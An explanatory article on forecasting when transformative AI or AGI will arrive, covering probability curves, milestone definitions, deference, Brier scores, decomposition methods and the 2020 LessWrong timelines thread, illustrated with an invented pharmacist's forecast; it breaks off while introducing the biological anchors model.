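# Writing Down Your Own AI Timeline: Methods for Forecasting Transformative AI and Evidence on Whether They Improve Judgement

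## What a personal AI timeline is

A personal AI timeline is one person's set of probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The milestone is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In a timeline exercise, people write down their probabilities and their reasons for them. AI researchers and professional forecasters do this, as do people making personal decisions, such as whether to begin a five-year PhD.

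In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) called it fashionable to ask people for their AI timelines, and suspected that only a small fraction of those who answer have worked out their own view.

### Why a spread of dates

The usual answer is a single year, and a single year hides most of what a careful forecaster believes. Take Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduced Kokotajlo's probabilities for AI that equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The likeliest single year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. The middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (Kokotajlo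 has since moved his dates earlier, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) records.)

Ord objects to summarising Kokotajlo's probability curve as "four years" because almost everyone hears "three to five years". Kokotajlo meant something closer to "maybe next year, maybe six presidential terms from now". The short answer is also bad for planning. Ord reads the curve as giving 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Someone with this forecast who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of their own probability.

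The reception of *AI 2027* shows how a named year can be mistaken for a confident prediction. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers still implied that the authors had been confident of 2027, then reported a delay by comparing the authors' old most likely year with a new median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected the record and admitted that the authors had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

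### Reading a cumulative curve

An invented person might fill in a timeline like this:

| Date | Chance that the milestone has arrived | Points added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 10% | 10 |
| End of 2031 | 30% | 20 |
| End of 2038 | 50% | 20 |
| End of 2060 | 75% | 25 |
| End of 2100 | 85% | 10 |
| Ever | 90% | 5 |
| Never | | 10 |

Plotting the middle column against the dates gives a cumulative curve. It cannot fall, because anything that has arrived by 2031 has also arrived by 2038. It is steepest from 2029 to 2031, the years this person thinks most likely, when it rises by nearly seven percentage points a year. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, which here is the end of 2038. As with Kokotajlo, the most likely years come well before the median, because so much of the probability is spread over a long tail of late dates. The curve also determines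 the yearly chance, which is the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

This curve levels off at 90%. The remaining 10% is the chance that AGI never arrives, which might cover a permanent ban, a collapse of civilisation or an insurmountable technical barrier. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that giving "never" any probability leaves the average arrival date undefined. People who talk of "a two-year timeline" must therefore mean something else, such as the median, or the average over only the cases in which AGI arrives.

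A timeline can mislead if it leaves out the chance that AGI never arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median year, if that happens, was 2050. Reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 would overstate this forecast, because half of 80% is 40%. If one person had given these answers, their overall chance would be 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and would pass 50% around 2057.

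A person's answers can also depend on whether they fill in the table starting from dates or from probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Half the respondents were given fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. The other half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years. Both groups were asked about the same milestone, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% point was 34 years away with fixed dates and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate. Anyone writing a timeline can try both ways and see how far apart their answers are.

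### A forecast of what?

In the same survey, the combined forecast for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people reached 50% in 2047, but the forecast for every *occupation* did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggest that answering earlier questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, may have shifted people's expectations before they reached the occupation question. The dates differ by about 70 years despite the similar wording, so a date means very little unless its exact milestone is stated.

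The term "transformative AI" comes with a fairly careful definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added three more concrete tests, any one of which would do:

- AI could perform every necessary function of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
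- AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than AGI. A system that reads scientific papers, forms hypotheses and designs experiments could transform the world even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

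The bar is also much higher than the word "transformative" suggests. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise puts AI's effects on business, and even the spread of mass surveillance, far short of this standard.

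Definitions of AGI vary even more. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its panel about a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, among others, on the ground that human cognition is not general. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already count as AGI.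 Two people who agree on the facts of AI progress can therefore still disagree about whether AGI has already arrived or will arrive in 2050.

In mid-2026, the crowd forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" one. A date also depends on whether it marks when AI could do something or when it will actually be used to do it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists confusing the two as a common mistake.

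Ord argues that the vague words can still be useful. Hikers can sensibly plan for walking into a cloud, even though none of them could name the step at which they entered it. But such a concept is less useful close up than from a distance, and Ord thinks we are now roughly at the close-up stage with AGI.

### Independent impressions

Suppose the person in the table first reached a median of 2045 from arguments alone, then moved it to 2038 after learning that most forecasters they respect expect the early 2030s. The 2045 median is their independent impression, which can draw on other people's reasons but gives no weight to their conclusions. The 2038 median is their all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to those conclusions.

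The distinction goes back to 12 April 2008, when Rolf Nelson complained in a comment on the group blog Overcoming Bias that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in everybody else's. Hal Finney responded on the blog that day with *Naming beliefs* (Finney, 2008), which asked readers for a name. He thought this kind of belief was arguably more helpful to know than one adjusted for other people's views, even for people inclined to side with the majority. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". Others preferred different names and the thread did not settle on one, according to the history in *Independent impression*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

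A year later, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk narrowed the definition so that an impression could use only evidence the person had verified. Robin Hanson objected that evidence comes in many degrees of indirectness, and asked whether something a person recently looked up in an encyclopedia is their impression or their belief. People then made little use of the idea until about 2017. In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) set out the version given above, in which a person may adopt other people's reasons but not their conclusions. He advises keeping track of both your impression and your all-things-considered view, saying which one you are reporting, and acting on the all-things-considered one.

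It is unclear whether anyone can keep the two apart. One reader of Aird's post worried that they would bleed into each other. Emrik, commenting on Clarke's post, argued that when an expert gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons when they are really using them as an excuse to adopt the date. This is a problem for a definition that allows borrowed reasons. Writing the reasons down probably helps a little, because a person can then ask whether their forecast would change if one of them turned out to be false.

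### Deference, inside views and outside views

Deference means adopting someone's conclusion, or moving towards it, because they hold it. Deferring to an expert can make someone less confident even when both think the same outcome is likely. For example, a person who is 90% sure of AGI by 2035 becomes less sure by adopting an expert's 70%. Much deference is partial. One of Clarke's sample answers belongs to an imaginary person who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into somebody else's model, got a median of 2030, and does not know whether they accept the model's assumptions.

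The terms "inside view" and "outside view" describe the kind of evidence behind an estimate. An inside view is an estimate from one's own model of how AI develops. An outside view is an estimate from similar past cases or, in looser usage, from other forecasts. This contrast is separate from the previous one, because an independent impression can rest on an outside view. For example, someone working alone might base an estimate on how often past technologies met their inventors' deadlines.

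People use the terms "inside view" and "outside view" inconsistently. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces them to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, for whom the outside view meant only the statistics of a class of similar cases. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed what he had heard people call an outside view since then, from trend extrapolation and expert surveys to the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. A well-known timelines model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra appears on both his "outside" and "inside" lists. He worries that the good record of real reference classes lends undeserved credibility to other methods, and he wants people to drop both terms. A critical reviewer of the post found this far too strong and would settle for asking people what they mean. The milder advice seems enough for a written timeline, where there is room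 to name the method.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. A good forecaster needs more than calibration. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

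The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and this kind of uninformative caution. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that an AI model will pass a certain test by June, 30% that a new export ban will be imposed, and 60% that a product will launch. The model passes, but neither the ban nor the launch happens. The penalties are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The average is 0.49 ÷ 3, or about 0.16, and most of it comes from the product launch forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) gives October 2025 scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional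 records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. Scores are comparable only on the same set of questions, because easy questions produce low scores.

This kind of scoring suits a timeline poorly. The penalty for the 10% for 2028 in the table will be 0.01 if the event hasn't happened when that year ends, or 0.81 if it has. The later rows will take decades to score, and they all concern the same event, so they are hardly separate tests. To find out whether a method of making timelines works, people have to try it on other questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. Most of the controlled evidence comes from such questions.

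### Three ways to reach a number

People who recommend timeline exercises disagree about where the numbers should come from. Some want a person to estimate alone before looking at anyone else's forecast, so that they find out what they themselves think. Others put their trust in decomposition: estimating the parts of a question separately and combining them by a stated rule. For AGI the parts might be how much computing power it needs and when somebody will be able to pay for that much. Still others would start from existing forecasts and depart from them only for a good reason, because a newcomer's private model is unlikely to beat the combined judgement of people who have studied the matter for years. In practice a person can mix all of these, but they have to begin somewhere, and the choice turns on four questions of fact:

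1. Does writing a timeline down expose assumptions that its author had not noticed?
2. Does decomposition make an estimate more accurate, or merely longer?
3. Does it help to estimate before seeing other forecasts? Anchoring, the pull of a number already seen on a later estimate, is a reason to go first. Egocentric discounting is a reason for doubt: people give others' estimates less weight, relative to their own, than the accuracy of those estimates warrants, and a person who has just committed a number to paper may do so all the more.
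4. Does the practice make a person's later forecasts any better?

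## The case for writing down your own view first

People who recommend estimating alone first think that writing down a number and some reasons makes it easier to learn from other people's. They don't usually claim that a newcomer's number will be more accurate than the crowd's. Psychologists have run experiments on whether estimating before or after consulting others also affects accuracy.

A written timeline can be very short and still give a stranger enough to disagree with. In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave his in two sentences of Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already smart enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. It still gets confused, makes things up and has a poor grasp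 of its situation, but he sees improvement on these problems, partly in measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a task AI can complete.

### Drawing the first curve

The full exercise has six steps:

1. Fix the milestone.
2. Draw the whole curve without looking up anyone's forecast.
3. Write down the reasons for its shape.
4. Name observations that would change it.
5. Date the page and save it.
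6. Read other people's forecasts, then draw a second curve beside the first.

Nadia, an invented hospital pharmacist, is deciding whether to start a five-year PhD in January 2027. She sits down with a blank page on 1 December 2026.

Her first idea for a milestone is "when AI can do my job", but this is unclear because her job includes handing over boxes and being legally responsible for what is in them. She settles on the public sale of an AI system that can do at least 90% of the jobs people did entirely on a computer in 2026, at least matching an average worker's quality and costing no more. The milestone counts as reached even if employers haven't switched to the system. AI companies often put too little work into defining their milestones. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 at all, but wished the company had defined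 its predictions better and made some intermediate ones.

Nadia now has to draw her curve, and she has no idea where to begin. She could start with a rule of thumb from *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), a LessWrong discussion in which people posted their curves. One user, datscilly, assumed that anything that has gone on for some time has an even chance of going on for as long again. If people have been trying to build AGI for T years, the chance that they succeed within the next t years is then t ÷ (T + t). Datscilly counted from 1956, the year of a famous summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College. In 2020 that gave a 25% chance within 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192.

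For Nadia, T is 70, so the rule gives 10 ÷ 80, or about 13%, by the end of 2036. The rule is crude, and one commenter pointed out that it always makes the immediate future the most likely time. Another suggested counting the years of work researchers have put in, which would make timelines much shorter because most of that work is recent. Nadia thinks 13% is far too low, so she has to explain why.

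She writes 15% by the end of 2031, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2046. Then she covers the page and asks herself in which year the chance reaches 50%. She answers 2036, but she had just given 35% for that year. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 showed the same kind of gap when asked in these two ways. After some thought, she revises her estimates to 20% by 2031 and 40% by 2036, which puts her median at about 2041.

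Nadia makes one more check before leaving her curve alone. A reader of the LessWrong thread asked Kokotajlo whether he really meant to give AGI such a low chance of ever arriving if it had not come by 2040. He worked out from his graph that the chance was about 30%, and stood by it because by then research might have stagnated or a war might have derailed everything. Nadia has 60 points of probability left after 2036, and 45 of them fall before 2100. So if AI hasn't passed her test by 2036, she thinks it 75% likely to do so later in the century, and she is happy with that figure.

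### How precise should it be?

Nadia wrote 40% for 2036, but she couldn't tell you why she chose that over 35% or 50%. Critics of precise timelines think that in that case she shouldn't write 40%. If she has no reason to prefer 40% to 50%, they argue, an honest forecast is a range that includes both. She may still have good grounds for rejecting 5%.

One participant in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* found an easy way to admit this. They gave chances of 5%, 10% and 50% to three scenarios, then guessed where each number might end up after five more hours of thought. The answers were 1–25%, 1–30% and 20–80%. Nadia tries it and gets 25–55% for 2036. Ranges are awkward to average, score or bet on, so she keeps 40% as her working number and writes the range next to it. That seems to address most of the complaint, though it wouldn't satisfy a critic who wants to drop the single number altogether.

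Ord worries instead that people's curves are too narrow. In his Forethought essay he argues that when well-informed people keep disagreeing, each should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. A narrow curve leaves very little chance that the people who disagree with you see things more clearly than you do, but Ord says that among equals this happens half the time. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from three to a hundred years ahead. He adds that the forecasts of people with opposite reputations overlap more than is commonly thought. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each drew a curve for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but much of their probability fell on the same years.

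Expert disagreement is a reason to widen the second curve, but it doesn't seem to apply to the first, which the forecaster draws before looking at what the experts think. The first curve can be as narrow as the person's own reasons justify, and sometimes they justify a sharp peak. When a reader told the AI researcher Ethan Perez that the peak in his curve looked suspicious, Perez replied that if existing methods were going to produce AGI at all, he expected them to do it within a window of about 13 years, before they ran into hardware limits or a fundamental technical problem. A hospital pharmacist probably has no such argument, so her curve should be wide even before she considers expert disagreement.

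### Reasons, and what would change them

Nadia ties each of her reasons to a part of the curve. The curve rises fastest before 2032 because the AI tools at her hospital went from unreliable arithmetic to checking whole discharge prescriptions in three years. It slows down after 2036 because she suspects the last few kinds of computer work will be much harder than the rest. The 15% she leaves for "after 2100 or never" covers war, a lasting ban and technical barriers nobody has thought of.

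Then she picks a test to watch for. If an AI system can run her pharmacy's stock ordering for a month without correction by the end of 2027, she will raise her 20% for 2031 to 35%. If it can't, she will cut it to 10%. Her current 20% has to equal the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. She must therefore think there is a 40% chance that AI will pass the test (0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 20). If 40% sounds wrong to her, she has to change one of the other numbers.

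A participant in the 2020 thread made a similar list and sorted it by effort. Some things could change their mind in five minutes, such as a more specific definition of "human level", or learning that Kokotajlo was a superforecaster. (Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't.) Others, such as the year by which computing power would overtake the higher estimates for the human brain, would take a longer discussion. News about who believes what belongs with the second curve, so Nadia leaves it off her list for now.

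Memory is a poor substitute for a dated, saved page. The AI researcher Rohin Shah went back to his entry in the thread to report that his timeline had become shorter, with a median of roughly 2045. He then found that his median in 2019 had apparently been about 2040, so his new one was still later than where he had started. Kokotajlo returned after a year and said that his median had moved from about 2035 to 2030. His median alone would not have shown that he had nonetheless lowered his probability for the years up to 2025. He did so because he had learned that scaling up takes a lot of software engineering, and eventually new chip factories, as well as money.

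### The second curve, and whether it matters

Nadia then reads other people's forecasts. Alexander's milestone is close to hers, but his median is seven years earlier. Ord's milestone is more demanding, and his median is still three years earlier than hers. She moves her median part of the way towards theirs and, as Clarke recommends, writes down whom she is deferring to.

| By the end of | First curve, drawn alone | Second curve, after reading others |
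|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% | 10% |
| 2031 | 20% | 30% |
| 2036 | 40% | 45% |
| 2046 | 60% | 70% |
| 2100 | 85% | 90% |
| After 2100 or never | 15% | 10% |

Her median is now about 2038. Does any of this help her decide about the PhD, which would end in December 2031?

Suppose, pessimistically, that the PhD is worth nothing to her if AI passes her test before she finishes. On the first curve she has an 80% chance of finishing in time, so for the PhD to be the better choice, finishing it has to be worth at least 1.25 times as much (1 ÷ 0.8) as an alternative that pays off straight away. On the second curve it has to be worth about 1.43 times as much (1 ÷ 0.7). Switching curves changes her decision only if she values a finished PhD at between 1.25 and 1.43 times the alternative. In the Forethought essay, Ord does a similar calculation for writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years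 to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

Some people in AI policy and campaigning think most decisions are like this. They argue that the most useful work is worth doing across any reasonable range of dates, and that a plan upset by every new forecast was probably too fragile already. They have also seen people give up good projects because the biggest benefits would come after the median date, as if later dates didn't count. That mistake is a good reason to draw a whole probability curve, not just a median. But the critics are right that refining a timeline is of little use to someone whose plans wouldn't change as a result.

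Nadia can find out which case she is in before she spends a week on the numbers. If she thinks the PhD is worth twice the alternative, she would turn it down only if the chance of AI passing her test by the end of 2031 were above 50%. Neither of her curves comes near 50%, so she can stop working on them.

### The 2020 forecasting thread

In August 2020 a group on LessWrong tried something close to this exercise. Ben Pace and Kokotajlo set up the thread with a colleague from Ought, which made Elicit, then a tool for drawing probability curves. The language model GPT-3 had recently come out, and several participants were trying to work out how much it should change their timelines.

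Elicit supplied the template. You entered probabilities for as many date ranges as you liked between January 2021 and January 2100, and a separate probability for anything later, including "never". You could then save the curve with a timestamp and overlay it on someone else's. The organisers offered "extra credit" for explaining your reasoning, and for adding the curve of someone you disagreed with and guessing why you disagreed.

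Fourteen people posted forecasts. The organisers' write-up, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, combined them into one curve, weighted by the votes each received from readers. The combined curve had a median of June 2047, and its most likely date was November 2033. Individual medians ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

Part of that spread came from the question, which asked about "human-level AGI" and left people to decide what that meant. Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models, required a system that made no silly mistakes. He thought ordinary computers would never meet that standard, but that quantum computers might between 2035 and 2037. He said he would roughly agree with Perez, whose median was 2046, if AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average. Shah didn't know what people meant by AGI and forecast transformative AI instead.

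The write-up calls the loose question a surprising success because it exposed such differences between people. Someone working alone has no one to differ with and may never notice that their milestone is vague, so Nadia was right to define hers first.

Two participants posted revised forecasts. Pace first gave 30% to a future in which the world becomes stable enough to prevent anyone from building AGI on their own, and waits until it is safe. He agreed with a reader who called this wildly optimistic, and his second version gave 15% to everything after 2100, including the collapse of civilisation. Perez had put 25% on existing methods leading to AGI and 75% on AGI needing fundamental breakthroughs, which might come at any time in the century or later. After feedback from another researcher, Adam Gleave, he raised his chance of AGI arriving after 2100 or never from 5% to 15%.

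*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* reports that several more people changed their minds outside the thread. It partly credits the layout, because most forecasts tied each block of probability to an assumption, so readers could object to a specific block. This is weak evidence that the exercise works. Nobody knows whether the revised curves were any better, and one of Pace's corrections was to move some probability he had put in the wrong box by mistake.

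The full curves also let a reader turn one disagreement into a proposed bet. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance before 2030, and a user called SDM gave it 5%. The reader set the odds at the average, 22%, and proposed that SDM pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI came before 2030 and Kokotajlo pay SDM $22 if it didn't. By their own probabilities, each could expect to gain $17. SDM accepted. Kokotajlo objected that if he won, he would either be dead or have much less need for money.

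The thread had no record of what people thought before they read each other's entries. One participant built their curve on datscilly's, and another said other commenters had been a main influence. When someone asked Kokotajlo whether his forecast already accounted for people who disagreed with him, he said it did, but only slightly, and that he had never tried to draw one that didn't.

As a remedy, Perez proposed in a comment on the write-up that everyone show two curves, one from before they had seen the others' and one from after. He suspected that the two would often look quite different. His own possible second curve, given in a reply, put 25% of the weight on his view of existing methods, 60% on datscilly's forecast and 15% on "after 2100 or never", which moved his median from 2046 to 2040. Perez thought the new curve represented his beliefs better, but he worried about double counting,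 because datscilly's rule arguably already covers AGI built with existing methods. Showing both curves makes this kind of problem much easier to spot.

### Why not just defer?

Nadia could have skipped the first five steps and copied Alexander's numbers, since he has thought about AI for far longer than she has. One writer who used to reason this way half-seriously considered assigning each face of a die to a different forecaster, rolling it, and planning a career around whichever timeline came up. By March 2026, the writer had come to think this was a way to avoid the subject while feeling humble and rigorous.

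Their first complaint was that people who defer blindly can't update. This is a little too strong, since Nadia could copy Alexander's new numbers whenever he published them. But between his updates, she wouldn't know how to interpret the news. If AI systems suddenly got much better at month-long projects, she couldn't tell whether he had already expected it.

She also could not explain her view to anyone, or notice when the reasons behind it had stopped applying. People who want to work on AI need reasons for their timelines even more than they need an accurate date.

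The writer also argued that copying other people's views makes group forecasts less useful. A survey or forecasting platform is useful because its participants know different things. If seven out of ten people copy the same forecaster, the average of all ten is mostly that forecaster's opinion, but it looks like agreement. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda describes how this apparent agreement can grow. In his example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob has doubts about relying on Alice alone, but he sees two people who agree and works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three people who agree. To avoid starting such a chain, Nanda tries to keep his independent impression separate from his all-things-considered view.

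Deferring is also harder than it sounds, because you have to choose whom to defer to. Nadia could bet on the track records of superforecasters or on the inside information of the heads of AI companies, but she can't choose well without knowing something about the subject. The writer ranked thoughtful deference above blind deference, and understanding the questions above both, but was not asking anyone to learn machine learning from scratch and ignore every existing forecast.

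Nanda is more lukewarm about the benefits for accuracy. He doubts that forming your own view is the best way to be right, since you can easily find several people who are smarter than you and have thought about a problem for longer, and average their views. He accepts the argument about groups but wouldn't give it more than 5% of his effort. His main reason for forming his own views is motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and his second is the quality of his research. Neither gives Nadia much reason to have a private timeline unless she plans to work on AI.

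His practical advice is still useful. He suggests opening a blank document, setting a timer for an hour and writing out the case for your view. If you run out of things to write, he suggests going back over whatever seems confusing or doubtful and adding every counter-argument you can think of. He also likes to repeat people's views back to them in his own words and ask what he has got wrong. Nanda had views on the importance of AI safety in mind, but both methods work just as well for a view on when transformative AI will arrive.

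Nanda warns against expecting too much independence from this exercise. One example in his post is a timeline of about 30 years, based on comparing AI's computing needs with the size of the human brain. It assumed that computing power is what holds AGI back, which he believed partly because of some rough arguments and partly because lots of smart people did. Even with that deference, he counts the timeline as progress over a vague sense that AGI will happen eventually. He has since called forming a view with no deference wildly impractical, because it would take expertise in economics, hardware, finance, politics and deep learning, among other things, and he guesses that nobody comes close to having it all. He defers a lot when he makes big decisions, and Nadia should do the same and use her second curve.

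One data scientist with a master's degree and several years of work in machine learning read two of the standard books on AI risk and took a course on AI safety, but still couldn't say what they thought. This was partly because they feared where the answer might lead. They also noticed that they had been acting as a more agreeable version of themselves in discussions, so new arguments changed what they would say without changing their real opinion. Writing in private might have helped them work out that opinion, though it probably wouldn't have eased the fear.

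Nanda found the pressure to form his own view so stressful that he almost gave up on entering the field. He now tells people that they don't have to form one, and that they can do plenty of good work without it. Someone who still has no forecast after an hour of trying can copy one from a person they trust, write that person's name next to it, and move on.

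## The case for building a timeline from parts

Nadia wrote 40% for the end of 2036 but couldn't say why it wasn't 35% or 50%. People who favour decomposition would say her question was too big and she should split it up. Some decompositions contain three numbers and others several dozen, but most multiply steps, weigh scenarios, or compare a requirement with a trend.

### Multiplying steps

Some milestones can't arrive until several other things have happened. A forecaster can list those steps and multiply their chances, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened:

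P(milestone) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Nadia might list three steps for 2036 and give each a probability, assuming the earlier steps happen. AI companies have to keep buying much more computing power every year (80%), AI systems have to become reliable at projects that take a person a month (65%), and somebody has to sell such a system for no more than a worker costs (80%). Multiplying the three gives 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.8, or about 42%, which is close to her original 40%.

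She would get a different answer if she forgot the word "given" and considered the price on its own. She might then put the chance of a low price at 50%, and the product would fall to 26%. But the price only matters in a world with plenty of computing power and very capable AI, where a low price is more likely.

Multiplying also gives too low an answer if one of the steps isn't necessary. Better software might get AI past Nadia's test even if spending on computing power stalled. If she gives that a 10% chance in the 20% of cases where spending stalls, she should add 0.2 × 0.1, or two percentage points, to her estimate. Her estimate then combines two scenarios, one where spending stalls and one where it doesn't.

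### Weighting scenarios

The formula for a weighted mixture is:

P(milestone) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each w is the chance that a scenario is true, and each p is the chance that transformative AI arrives by a given date in that scenario. The scenarios must not overlap, and the weights w must add up to 100%.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that current methods are enough for AGI and a 40% chance that it needs a new idea. If current methods are enough, she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. If it needs a new idea, she gives it a 10% chance. Her overall probability of AGI by 2036 is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%.

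If the person raises the first weight from 60% to 80%, the answer becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. This 20-point increase raises the result by only 8 points, because the chances in the two scenarios are 40 points apart (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). If both scenarios had the same chance of arrival by 2036, the weight would make no difference, and this person could skip the question of whether AI needs a new idea.

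To find the input that matters most, vary each one across the range you find believable and leave the others alone. With some invented ranges:

| Input | First guess | Believable range | Answer across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 60% | 40–80% | 26–42% |
| Arrival by 2036 if they are | 50% | 30–70% | 22–46% |
| Arrival by 2036 if AGI needs a new idea | 10% | 5–20% | 32–38% |

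This person should spend their next hour estimating how quickly current methods would lead to AGI, and hardly any time on the last row. To draw a full curve, they would keep the weights and estimate new chances of arrival by each date. Ethan Perez's curve in the 2020 LessWrong thread was a mixture of much the same two scenarios.

### Comparing a requirement with a trend

The most ambitious models set a required level of something, such as computing power, and ask when a growing supply will reach it. If growth is steady, the waiting time is:

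years = log(required level ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If AGI needs 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest AI systems use, and the supply grows tenfold a year, the wait is three years. If the supply grows fourfold a year, it is about five.

This gives a single date, but a timeline needs a spread of dates, so modellers give each input a range of values. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The model's probability that the milestone arrives by 2036 is the share of runs in which it does.

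### When AI can do the work, and when it does

Decomposition also helps separate two events that people often give a single date. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, the Astral Codex Ten post that Nadia read for her second curve, gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Alexander then estimates a "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and AI has so far spread faster. Regulation is the main reason to expect a long gap. The gap could also be very short, because a capable enough AI could install itself and train the staff.

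The median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians, so adding the two medians to get 2044 may not give the median date for AI doing half of knowledge work. Counting the combinations that lead to that result by 2037 is safer. There is a 12.5% chance that the capability arrives by 2034 and then spreads within three years (0.5 × 0.25). There is another 6% chance that it arrives by 2027, which Alexander thinks 25% likely, and takes between three and ten years to spread (0.25 × 0.25). Other combinations would also work, so his numbers imply at least a 19% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2037, if the time it takes to spread doesn't depend on the arrival date. The chance that AI *could* do the work by then is over 50%.

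Alexander also estimates the time from the same starting point to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median is four years, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI arrives while offices are still adjusting to less capable AI.

Differences over gaps like these may explain why people who expect AGI at similar times disagree so much about everything else. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. Forecasting only the date of AGI would hide that disagreement.

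In his timeline, Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on when AGI will arrive, and he sides with Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He considers the effect of AI on AI research one of the biggest gaps in his understanding.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known timelines model of the early 2020s. It compared a requirement with a trend, and had four main inputs:

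- how much computation it would have taken to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020
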